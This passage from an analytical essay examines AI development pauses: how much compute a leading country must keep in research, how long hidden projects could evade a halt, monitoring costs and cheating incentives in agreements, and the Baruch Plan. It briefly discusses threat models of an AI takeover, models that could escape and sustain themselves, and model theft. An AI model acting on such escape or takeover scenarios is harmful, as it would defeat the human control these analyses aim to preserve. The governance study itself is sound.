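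If the leader in the 60-point example slowed from 10 points a month to 4, the gap would settle at 15 points. At 2 points a month, the gap would shrink towards zero without reaching it. At 1 point a month, the leader would stay ahead for about 16 months, only about four months longer than if it stopped completely.

Slowing down also reduces how long the leader can stop later. With a gap of 15 points, the leader could halt for only 5.2 months before the follower caught up, compared with 12 months at the beginning.

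In Gan's full calibration, the slowest safe pace is 13 percent of full speed. Because research speed rises with the square root of compute, the leader could maintain that pace with 0.86 percent of its compute in capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If it used 0.5 percent, it would lose the lead after about 20 months.

Staying ahead doesn't guarantee safety. In Gan's scenario, the benefit of the leader pausing for 12 months to do safety research depends on whether the country that finishes first can then remove the danger from the other's AI. If it can, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 80 percent when both countries race to 29 percent with the pause. If it can't, the chance falls only from 99 percent to 94, because the follower still goes through the dangerous period with weaker safety work.

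The timing of a slowdown matters too. A rule that makes researchers use older models, similar to the waiting period Amodei proposes, raises the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 87 percent when the follower is racing. It delays the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous and the follower can catch up. Capping research at 5 percent of compute from the start, and devoting 25 percent to safety, lowers the chance to 41 percent.

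### The case for counting chips

Parrack bases his case for slowing down on America's ninefold advantage in compute, which he regards as a lead of several years, rather than on its lead of only a few months in research. He proposes pacing, which means running research below maximum speed while continuing to sell AI, so that the leader keeps its customers and keeps using its chips. He doesn't claim that the United States could stop completely without losing its lead.

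Parrack estimates that a leading lab with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart would do research 1.9 times as fast. He also argues that even if the two countries' AI systems were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many. He thinks this would be enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker and still have more AI workers than China for everything else.

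Other estimates of the ratio are somewhat lower. Freedom Frequency gives seven to one, and RAND's 2025 paper *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* estimated that the United States had 77 percent of total compute and China had 12 percent, or about six to one. By the square-root rule, all these ratios imply that American research would be 2.5 to 3 times as fast as Chinese research if each country pooled all its chips, so the differences between them matter little compared with how each country divides its chips among companies.

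CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the key question is whether China can concentrate enough compute in one lab, and that national totals "are not what matter". It estimates that China has enough chips to match training runs that use about 100,000 processors, and possibly several times that many. But if current trends continue, it expects a single frontier model to need millions of processors by 2030, which would make China's national total matter again.

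Parrack replies that if China put half its compute into research, each American frontier lab could match that amount with a small fraction of its own. Half of China's compute is one eighteenth of America's. A company with a third of American compute would need a sixth of its chips to match that, which seems feasible. A company with a tenth would need more than half of its chips, so the reply works best for the largest companies. RAND adds that training frontier models takes only part of a country's compute, and that China's shortage of compute also limits how widely it can deploy AI and how many approaches it can try.

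A failure of export controls would reduce the leader's compute advantage. The AI Futures Project expected the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, making expensive chips that lag behind the frontier, and expected China to rely partly on smuggled chips. Anthropic was less confident in May 2026. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, the United States leaves loopholes in the controls open and Chinese companies quickly catch up. The square-root rule partly protects Parrack's argument, since halving a lab's compute advantage from 3.5 to 1.75 would reduce its advantage in research speed only from 1.9 to 1.3. But the leader would then have to put twice as much of its compute into research to keep up, which would leave less for safety.

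The United States might also slow down too much and accidentally lose its lead. Parrack's argument suggests that it could recover by putting more compute into research than China does. If an American lab fell one month behind and then moved 1.9 times as fast, it would catch up in a little over a month. In Gan's model, the leader can recover even after waiting three years. The follower overtakes it, but the leader still finishes first, less than four months after restarting.

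That result depends on the follower being very slow on its own and on the leader buying chips throughout the wait. The leader also recovers too late if the follower can do something decisive during the months it is ahead. Parrack's ninefold advantage in numbers would help against an equal system, but less against a much better one.

### Parrack's ratios in Gan's equations

Parrack and Gan agree on how compute affects research speed but disagree about how much research the follower can do by itself. Gan's follower does research as if it had 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Parrack's ratios put China at about 29 percent when comparing leading labs, or 11 percent when comparing countries. The last two columns below show the results of using Parrack's ratios in Gan's equations, assuming that both sides spend the same share of their compute on research and that the raw lead is still six months.

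| | Gan's calibration | Leading labs, 3.5 to 1 | Whole countries, 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's | 13% | 53% | 33% |
| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | 81% | 24% | 53% |
| How long the leader could stop | 12 months | About 6.8 months | About 8.4 months |
| Compute the leader must keep in research | 0.9% | 14% | 5.6% |

If Parrack's ratios are right, and Chinese researchers use their chips about as well as American researchers do, the leader could safely stop completely for roughly seven or eight months, not twelve. It could still move at a slower pace indefinitely, but it would have to keep far more of its compute in research than Gan's figure suggests.

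One option proposed by Lifland and colleagues would reserve 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety work that companies publish, leaving 5 percent for capability research. That 5 percent is well above the minimum in Gan's calibration, but well below it using the ratio for leading labs, in which case a Chinese lab would eventually overtake the leader. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean suggest a cap of 15 percent, just above the minimum for leading labs. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capability by a year, which would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

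### What to measure

Estimates differ widely on how fast Chinese developers would advance with nothing to copy, which is the most useful thing to know. In Gan's model, a follower would keep less than a fifth of its present speed if all diffusion stopped. With Parrack's ratios, it would keep about half or three quarters.

*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. The crackdown may be a partial test of Gan's high estimate of diffusion, which would gain support if the gap widened quickly after companies blocked distillation. But tighter chip controls would also widen the gap, so researchers would need to separate the two effects, perhaps by comparing Chinese labs that had relied on distillation to different degrees.

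China also benefits from the United States in ways other than distillation. tilmanr and Schaeffer list smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers, and help from American models. Some of these would keep helping China as the gap closed. Smuggled chips keep working after the leader stops, so Gan's model should count them with the follower's own research. A Chinese lab could also keep using the leader's last public model as a research assistant.

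Estimates of the overall split are still rough. *America First* cites one by the researcher Gavin Leech for Moonshot's Kimi K3, but describes Leech's confidence in it as unclear. It also notes that American labs have adopted several techniques from Chinese labs. Gan's model leaves out diffusion in that direction, which would help a leader that had fallen behind to recover.

Chip counts would be easier to improve. Larsen and Dean want AI companies to disclose how they divide their compute, with independent auditors checking the figures. In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research and 19 percent on serving customers. These disclosures would show how much compute American companies could move to other uses, though the government would still have to estimate the Chinese figures. Testing the square-root rule would also help, because both analyses depend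 on it. If research speed rose in direct proportion to compute instead, a lab with 3.5 times the compute would be 3.5 times as fast, and it could slow down much more and still stay ahead.

Neither calculation holds if someone steals the leader's best model. The diffusion Gan describes closes the gap gradually, but a theft could close it in a day. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a state could easily steal a model, because a security startup, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. Parrack thinks a slower pace would give American labs time to improve their security, but until they do, a leader that stops could lose its lead sooner than even the shortest of these estimates.

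## How long a halt on everyone could last

If every developer stops, no follower is openly catching up, so the halt can outlast the leader's few months of advantage. How much longer it lasts depends partly on how it began. If the leader imposes the halt, by a pivotal act or by coercing countries that refuse, it has to find any hidden projects, and the people in charge have to keep agreeing with one another. If the leader negotiates the halt with its rivals, each of them can also withdraw, or cheat while appearing to comply. Better algorithms threaten both kinds of halt, because they let a hidden project do more with the chips it has.

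### What a hidden project could do with few chips

Carlsmith calculates how soon a hidden project would reach the level at which everyone else had stopped, using an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. A project with 10 percent of the leader's compute has to wait for the requirement to fall to a tenth, which takes 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. A project with 1 percent has to wait 6.6 halvings, or about four and a half years.

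The halving time could plausibly be between 5 and 14 months, so a project with 10 percent of the compute needed today might have to wait anywhere from 17 months to almost four years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites an even wider range of estimates, in which the compute developers need falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Halving time | Wait with 10% of the leader's compute | Wait with 1% |
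|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 20 times | 2.8 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 60 times | 2.0 months | 7 months | 13.5 months |

These are shares of the leader's compute, not the world's. In *AI 2040*, each government becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of the world's AI compute. If the company that built the best model had a fifth of the world's compute, that 1 percent would equal 5 percent of the company's. At eight months per halving, the hidden project would then need just under three years, rather than the four and a half it would need with 1 percent of the company's compute.

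The last column also applies to MIRI's draft treaty, which leaves training runs unmonitored if they are less than a hundredth the size of the largest run it allows. After one to four years, an unmonitored run could produce a model as capable as the largest permitted run could produce today.

The figure of 60 comes from Aaron Scher, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took several scores on a combined test and measured how fast the least training compute needed to reach each one fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Scher expects about 20-fold, but thinks anything from 2 to 200 is plausible. A critic in the comments called the method unreliable because the results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold a year, but still predicted a roughly 13-fold fall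 over the following year for one of the scores. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, guesses 10-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. The middle rows of the table are therefore more likely than the top or the bottom.

However, high estimates like Scher's describe how fast developers reach a capability that somebody else already has. Distillation helps them catch up. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. During a halt, people would probably still be using the best existing models, so a hidden project could distil them too, but this would help it only until it matched them.

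A hidden project that matches the best existing system may not be dangerous if everyone stopped early enough. Suppose a dangerous system would take ten times as much compute as the best existing one. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the hidden project would need another 2.2 years after catching up, so a halt that starts earlier can last longer.

### Why a halt would slow algorithms too

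Past rates of algorithmic progress come from years when companies were putting more and more money, people and chips into AI. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly if a halt greatly reduces the number of people working on capabilities and the compute for their experiments.

Ho gives two further reasons to expect this, though he was not writing about halts. First, much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may come from better training data, on which companies spend billions of dollars. A hidden project could not spend that much without attracting attention. Second, some methods save a larger share of the compute in larger runs. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less compute than an older design in small runs, and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. If nobody can train large models,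 developers lose part of the benefit of such methods. They also can't find out which new ideas work at scale, and many ideas that look good in small tests fail in large runs.

Better hardware would normally also help a hidden project. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give an estimate of about 30 percent a year for the growth in computation per dollar. But if governments track new chips from the factory, the project has to use older ones.

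AI that can do AI research would tend to shorten the time a halt could last. Most proposals for a halt let people keep using existing models, and a hidden project could use those models to improve algorithms. If the halt began late, these models might do the work of many researchers, and progress could be faster than the historical rate despite the shortage of chips.

### How governments could lose the ability to stop AI

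Barnett lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to halt AI. He sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each development would be to undo.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production | Operators defeat the monitoring of their chips |
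| Limits on training | Algorithms keep improving; new kinds of AI need far less training | Developers learn to spread training over many sites; limits on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one; a model's weights get out; a model that can sustain itself gets out | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; war breaks out or more countries become important in AI | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |

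Political resistance may be the most obvious obstacle to a halt today, but much of it could disappear in a crisis, since a government that refuses inspections can change its mind. By then the technical obstacles might be permanent, because nobody can erase knowledge of an algorithm once it is widely known, or prove that every copy of a model has been deleted.

The developments also make one another worse, since chips that governments have lost track of become more dangerous as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart calculate that if the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a model that took 10,000 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. Inspectors would therefore have to watch smaller and smaller sites, especially if developers could divide one training run among many of them. Smuggling adds to the problem. Barnett cites a March 2026 case in which American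 prosecutors charged a company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. At the price MIRI assumes, that sum would buy about 80,000 H100s, and Barnett estimates that a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train.

The biggest change comes when somebody trains a dangerous model. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, do much of the research needed to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. Once such a model exists, governments have to stop people from running it. This is harder than preventing its training, because training takes a large and conspicuous data centre and running the model takes only a few chips.

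Deleting the model would not solve this, because training leaves copies on many machines. Even a government that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival. If the model could do AI research, tracking human researchers would also achieve much less.

This is a serious problem for a leader that stops because it fears its newest system. If the fear is justified, the leader may already have trained a dangerous model, and other countries would have to trust that the leader was not secretly using that model. The problem also counts against the late pause that Greenblatt and Bostrom favour, because a late pause would be the hardest kind to extend to everyone.

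Barnett concedes that nobody knows exactly when any of these changes would make a halt impossible. He therefore wants governments to start now on the kind of off switch that he and Scher proposed, and to require companies to report what their models can do.

### Why an agreed halt gets harder to keep

Members of an agreement must worry about each other as well as outsiders. Gan models this as a game between a leading country and a follower six months behind that have agreed to a three-year pause. Either can comply or secretly resume development. If one resumes and the other finds out in time, both race. The leader's response window is the time the follower would need to catch up, initially 12 months.

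Gan says that agreements "have a clock" because this window shrinks even while both countries comply. Neither improves its AI during the pause, but both keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later has more compute and catches up sooner. A project that started after one year of the pause would need 8.6 months to catch up, and one that started after two years would need 5.7 months.

To work out when time runs out, Gan assigns a value to each outcome:

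| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other doesn't find out in time | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 |

These values combine the benefits of survival and of controlling advanced AI with the costs of development. They are based on a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries comply, 20 percent if one advances, and 40 percent if both race.

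The agreement has to meet two conditions. One is deterrence, which means cheating must not be worth more than complying. Complying is worth about 2.5. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if it is caught in time. If the chance of being caught is 32 percent, cheating is worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, which is also about 2.5. Monitoring therefore has to give at least a 32 percent chance of finding a secret project within the response window. If the window halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring for the same chance.

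The other condition is that both countries take part. Each pays for monitoring, and will do so only if it costs less than the country gains from cooperating. Complying is worth 2.5 to each country and racing is worth 1.0, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Cost at half price | Cost at double price |
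|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.43 | 1.72 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 0.50 | 2.02 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.73 | 2.91 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.90 | 3.60 |

At the standard price, monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months, when its cost passes 1.5 and the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. At half that price, cooperation holds until at least month 31.8, when too little of the three-year pause is left for a cheater to catch up before it ends. At twice the standard price, monitoring is too expensive from the first day.

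The date also depends on other assumptions. Cooperation holds only until month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart its own development after discovering a cheat, or if compute doubles every three months instead of every six. The follower's own research ability matters even more. With Parrack's estimates of Chinese and American compute, the follower would need only about 8.4 months to catch up, and Gan's results suggest that cooperation would then last between three and eight months. When comparing leading labs, the follower would need about 6.8 months, and cooperation could not start.

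Gan chose the values to illustrate the argument and had no evidence for them. The example also sets a low standard for monitoring. A 32 percent chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring at the start, at a cost of 5.2, far more than cooperation is worth to the governments.

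Deterrence also depends on a believable threat to resume racing. In the example, a country that catches a cheat prefers racing (1.0) to waiting (0.6). But Gan also tries the much higher risks from the model of AI progress behind the catch-up times, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than race, so the follower could cheat without fear of starting a race. The threat would become believable only after 6.1 months of safety research had made racing survivable enough, and after 10.4 months monitoring would cost too much. Governments that are very afraid of AI have more reason to agree to a halt, but are less able to enforce it by threatening to race. They would need other penalties, such as the sanctions and sabotage that MIRI's draft allows.

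Members can also make the halt last longer. If the follower matched the leader's safety research and the risk under cooperation fell from 10 to 6.8 percent, the agreement would hold until month 25.5. This supports Carlsmith's view that a halt should leave room for alignment research. Limiting the number of chips might extend it further, because the response window shrinks only when compute grows. Gan also assumes that a cheating country can use all the chips it normally uses for research. Under strict inspections, it would have to rely on chips it had hidden, or expel the inspectors and reveal what it was doing.

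*AI 2040*'s Plan A is more exposed to cheating, because its pause lasts five years and countries keep building data centres. But the growth in compute would help a cheat much less if the plan's scheme for putting each country's new data centres within the other's reach worked.

### Pressure inside the group that imposes a halt

An imposed halt doesn't require the follower to agree to monitoring or pay for it. According to Carlsmith, a leader that imposes a halt also has less need to share its methods with rivals when it decides whether development can safely resume. But Carlsmith warns that attacking AI projects to force a halt could lead to war between great powers.

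Even a leader that met no resistance might not use the time it gained. Thomas Cederborg argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* that the group in control can face "internal time pressure", which is pressure from within the group to go ahead. To isolate it, he imagines a group that has removed every outside threat.

The group's members have enhanced their own intelligence. They build a limited AI that copies them into computers, protects them from all competing projects, and gives them as long as they like to work. They can vote by majority to launch a far more powerful AI that would act on a chosen set of goals, or to take away some members' votes. They plan to study the leading proposal for those goals at length before launching anything.

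Then the most recently enhanced members notice that the latest procedure has changed their values. If the others find out, they may take away these members' votes, and with them any say in how the powerful AI works. The newly enhanced members therefore want to launch it soon, even if the proposal might have an undiscovered flaw. They are also the most capable people in the group, so they may persuade the rest. They could argue, truthfully, that further enhancement might produce someone with dangerous values.

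Cederborg thinks such a flaw could easily go unnoticed. One published proposal would have given extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and nobody pointed this out for years. People who are good at building an AI that pursues a given goal may not be good at finding flaws in that goal.

The story requires many unlikely things to happen together, and Cederborg uses it only to show that the problem can remain even under very favourable assumptions. In his other, more ordinary example, a large population controls the limited AI, and launching the powerful one requires a two-thirds majority in a referendum. A majority of that size supports one proposal, but a minority with different values grows every year. The majority may decide to launch while it still has the votes.

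The same could happen in a government that had imposed a halt. A president who expected to lose the next election might prefer to resume development under the administration's own rules than leave the decision to an opponent. Officials could reduce the temptation by requiring two successive governments to approve resuming development, though a government able to halt AI worldwide might also be able to change that rule.

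So even the copied researchers in Arbital's example, who have centuries to work, might use very little of that time. Cederborg's argument also applies to halts that governments agree on, since each government has internal rivals.

### Years or decades

MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could control chips and so prevent anyone from building a catastrophic system for at least a few years, and perhaps considerably longer, but he doubts it could do so for decades. Barnett thinks any halt of more than "a few months" would probably need some limits on research as well as control of chips.

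Most of this disagreement is about algorithms. Reversing the calculation for hidden projects shows how fast algorithms could improve without a hidden project catching up within a given time.

| Length of the halt | Fastest tolerable yearly improvement if a project hides 10% of the leader's compute | If it hides 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 10 years | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
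| 20 years | 1.12 times | 1.26 times |
| 30 years | 1.08 times | 1.17 times |

If progress is threefold a year, the low estimate, controlling chips would be enough to sustain a three-year halt as long as the largest hidden project had no more than a few percent of the leader's compute. At Ho's estimate of tenfold a year, it would not be enough unless the halt itself slowed progress considerably or began well before AI reached the dangerous level. Carlsmith suggests tightening the limits on compute over time, which would help until the limits covered clusters too small for governments to detect.

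A halt lasting decades would need an effective research ban. If a ban made algorithms improve ten times more slowly, yearly improvement would fall from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1.26, and a project with 1 percent of the leader's compute would need 20 years to catch up. MIRI's draft includes such a ban, so its goal is consistent with this arithmetic, but the ban would be difficult to enforce.

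Carlsmith expects a determined government to be fairly good at enforcing a halt within its own borders, since states already prohibit some research on chemical and biological weapons. But it is much harder for one country to be sure that another has no secret programme. The treaty banning biological weapons had no effective means of verification, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining it. Carlsmith also finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret AI research worldwide "extremely scary". Barnett is somewhat more hopeful, because few people can advance frontier AI and others might notice if a government recruited them.

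A long halt also has to survive more elections, wars and changes of leadership. If a halt had a 5 percent chance of collapsing for political reasons each year, it would have an 86 percent chance of lasting three years but only a 36 percent chance of lasting twenty. The true yearly risk is unknown, and it would probably fall if the danger from AI became obvious to the public.

The halt of a few years that Carlsmith describes is therefore the more realistic goal, and he thinks those years would be the most valuable for alignment research. The decades-long halt that MIRI describes is possible only if governments can suppress research as well as control chips. Suppressing research would be much easier before AI can do it by itself, because a secret programme would still have to recruit people.

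## Whether rivals would accept a halt proposed by the leader

Unless the leader can impose a halt, its rivals have to agree to one, and they may suspect that the real purpose of the offer is to preserve its lead. A freeze would leave the leader with the best models and, if the leader is the United States, most of the chips. It could keep using both in its economy and armed forces, and it would still be ahead when the halt ended. The leader, in turn, worries that a rival will use the halt to catch up in secret.

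### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. Carlsmith thinks this may make the situation look harder than it is. He imagines a country that expects a 50 percent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both wait. If the rival races, the country has good reason to race too, because winning means a lower risk and a world order it prefers. But if the rival waits, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and the preferred world order may not be worth that.

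In this second kind of game, which game theorists call a stag hunt, each player prefers to wait if the other waits and to race if the other races. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of whom may leave to chase a hare.

The game the two countries are in depends on how they value the outcomes. Carlsmith gives no values, so suppose that extinction is worth 0 to a country, a world order it leads is worth 100, and waiting leads to an order halfway between its own and its rival's. Suppose also that each is equally likely to win if both race, and that their beliefs are symmetric, so each thinks it is the safer developer.

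| Own choice | Rival's choice | Rival's order worth 50 | Rival's order worth 0 | Rival's order worth 50, and a halt leads to it | Rival's order worth 50, no danger from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 67.5 | 45 | 45 | 75 |
| Race | Wait | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Race | Race | 35 | 25 | 35 | 75 |
| Wait | Race | 20 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

If a country values its rival's order at 50, the game is a stag hunt, and the country should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 46 percent likely to wait. If it considers the rival's order as bad as extinction, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The change happens when the rival's order is worth about 11, so a country can strongly dislike that order and still prefer a mutual halt to winning.

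The follower's suspicion has a similar effect. If the follower expects the halt to end in a world led by the leader, waiting is worth only 45 to it, and it would do better to race while the leader waits. It would still sign the agreement, since 45 is better than the 35 it gets if both race, but it would cheat if it could. To make waiting the better choice, the leader would have to offer terms that the follower values at more than about 56. In this example, such terms are only slightly better for the follower than living under the leader's order, so a modest concession might be enough.

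A leader also needs more trust in its rival than a follower does before it agrees to wait. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning a race, it should wait only if it thinks the follower is at least 58 percent likely to wait too. The follower's threshold is only 26 percent, because it would probably lose the race anyway.

An actor who doubts the danger fits neither game. It would race whatever its rival did, and might not even want a halt that bound everyone. In the last column, a mutual halt is worth 75, the same as a race with even odds. If the doubter has an 80 percent chance of winning, a race is worth 90 to it, so it has no reason to negotiate. With a 20 percent chance, it expects only 60 from a race and would prefer the halt. Carlsmith similarly says that countries unconvinced of the alignment risk might still join to stop one of the others from seizing military supremacy. A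 follower could therefore accept a halt without sharing the leader's fears, though somebody would have to monitor the follower closely.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma and change the payoffs. They lower the value of a mutual race because of its risks. They also lower the value of racing alone, to the same level as waiting together, because the winner may not be able to dominate the others. For example, it could lose its advantage to theft or sabotage, or lose control of its AI. With these payoffs, racing is still never worse than waiting, so their case against racing also depends on the claim that cooperation has benefits of its own.

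The arguments about beliefs are more persuasive. A country that races may convince its rival that racing is necessary, and Carlsmith gives the same warning about assuming that the other side will defect. Treasury Secretary Bessent's reason for refusing to pause was that China wouldn't. In a stag hunt, that belief is enough to keep both countries racing even when each would pause if the other did.

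### Reassuring a rival that fears for its survival

A rival may fear more than coming second. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what happens if other governments believe that the United States will soon have AI powerful enough to end their existence as sovereign states, which the paper calls "trampling". Patell and Guest think such an advantage may well be impossible. But a government that believed in it might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war, so the United States would be safer if it could convince others that it would not use AI this way.

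A promise is hard to believe for two reasons. First, powerful AI would change how much a penalty matters. A fine that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed, and a country that dominated the world would have little to fear from a bad reputation. Second, the people in charge change, and even the same people might want different things once they had overwhelming power.

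A country can't show that it is sincere about stopping by making a large sacrifice up front, although a company can. A country that planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more from avoiding an early attack than a peaceful country would, so it would make the sacrifice too. A penalty for breaking the promise to stop is better, but it works only if it is at least as large as an aggressive government's gain from domination.

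Patell and Guest go through the following measures.

| Measure | What the United States would do | Their view of its credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Repeat its assurances regularly | Weak alone because talk is cheap, but it shows whether rivals believe the other measures |
| Model specifications | Have developers write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how their AI should behave | A useful signal, but nobody can yet guarantee that AI will follow them |
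| Hardware limits | Use chips that prevent AI from having especially threatening abilities | Possibly several years away, and AI that is good at research could still help design weapons |
| Appointments | Choose officials with a record of restraint | Weak alone |
| Oversight of secret weapons | Tell more of Congress about weapons developed with AI | Some reassurance, but it might suggest that such weapons are coming |
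| War powers | Require the president to consult Congress before a first strike | Raises the political cost of an attack |
| Escrow | Keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control, and lose them if it attacks | One of the more promising signals, but the right amount is hard to set and the United States might take the chips back by force |
| Active shields | Build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | Could rule out a first strike if rivals could check them, nobody could fool them, and they made up enough of the arsenal |
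| Automatic degradation | Set important assets to shut down if it strikes first | A false alarm could be disastrous, and the United States could build replacements |

A measure that sounds strong can fail because of its details. For example, one past bill would have required consultation only for combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI might meet neither condition. The last three measures in the table are speculative, and Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

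They conclude that the United States would struggle to reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain such power and wanted to use it. Real governments are less certain, so several measures together might lower their fear enough to prevent an attack. The measures don't have to be permanent, because the rival may expect to catch up.

Rivals would find a promise to halt easier to believe than a promise of restraint, because inspectors can partly check whether the leader is building the powerful system. A promise of restraint concerns how the leader would behave after building it. But the leader keeps its existing models during a halt, and its rivals will want to know what happens when development resumes. They might accept a halt more readily if it came with some of these measures. Escrow is the closest fit, since *AI 2040* already has each country build its new data centres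 within the other's reach.

The timing of the offer matters too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States should race ahead and offer China a deal once it was clearly going to win, including a promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Rendall and colleagues object that China might start a preventive war before then, and that the plan assumes the American government cares about safety. By Patell and Guest's reasoning, China would also have the least reason to believe the promise then, because it could no longer punish the United States for breaking it. A leader only a few months ahead has less to offer, but its rival can still punish it for breaking a promise.

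### Approval and the leader's methods

An agreement also needs a way to decide when development can continue. A developer would submit a safety case, meaning its evidence and argument that the next system is safe. If an international body judged the case, the leader would have to assume that any methods it revealed would reach its rival, as Carlsmith warned.

Sharing its methods would be much worse for the leader than stopping in place. The leader would give up its lead in algorithms and could not take the methods back if the agreement collapsed. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, methods that cut the requirement in half would save a rival's hidden project about eight months.

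Carlsmith sees a few ways around the problem, none of them easy:

- The countries could share their methods freely and compete only in other ways. If the leader can't keep its secrets from spies anyway, it gives up less than it seems to.
- They could stop without any procedure for approving further development, in which case nobody has to submit a safety case, but nobody has agreed how the halt ends either.
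- They could find evaluators both sides trust, or have AI do more of the checking. An AI might read the safety case and report only its verdict, but each government would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with it.

Sharing the leader's methods for building AI systems would do the most to reassure a follower that the halt wasn't a trick, because the follower could then restart from nearly the same position, and the leader's only advantage would be its extra chips. But this is also the concession that the leader's security officials are most likely to refuse. Sharing safety research is a smaller problem, since developers can often publish it without revealing how to build a more capable system.

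### The Baruch Plan

The United States made a similar offer in June 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed putting atomic energy under international control. A new authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had, and give the authority its knowledge of how to make them.

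The Soviet Union objected to the order of these steps. It would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had its weapons and knowledge. A few days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that reversed the order. Countries would destroy all their bombs within three months, and the system of control would be worked out separately. The Soviet government also refused to give up its veto, and it saw foreign ownership and inspection of its industry as interference by a body on which America's friends would have a majority. It did not help that the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July.

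In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan for international control of atomic energy by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and spies had supplied an American design. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States did. A month earlier, the CIA still thought the most likely date was 1953.

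Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan, but the terms he was offered gave him little reason to agree, because the leader would have made its main concession last. MIRI's draft treaty avoids one of the Soviet objections by giving both the United States and China a veto, though this would let either country block a decision against itself. *AI 2040* avoids another by having both countries submit to inspection at the same time.

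The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, and several of the differences favour an agreement on AI. A nuclear bomb threatens the enemy and not its owner, so each side was safer with one whatever the other did. A misaligned superintelligence would also threaten its builder, which makes a stag hunt possible. A freeze in 1946 would have left the Soviet Union with no bombs, whereas a freeze in 2026 would leave China with AI only months behind that of the United States.

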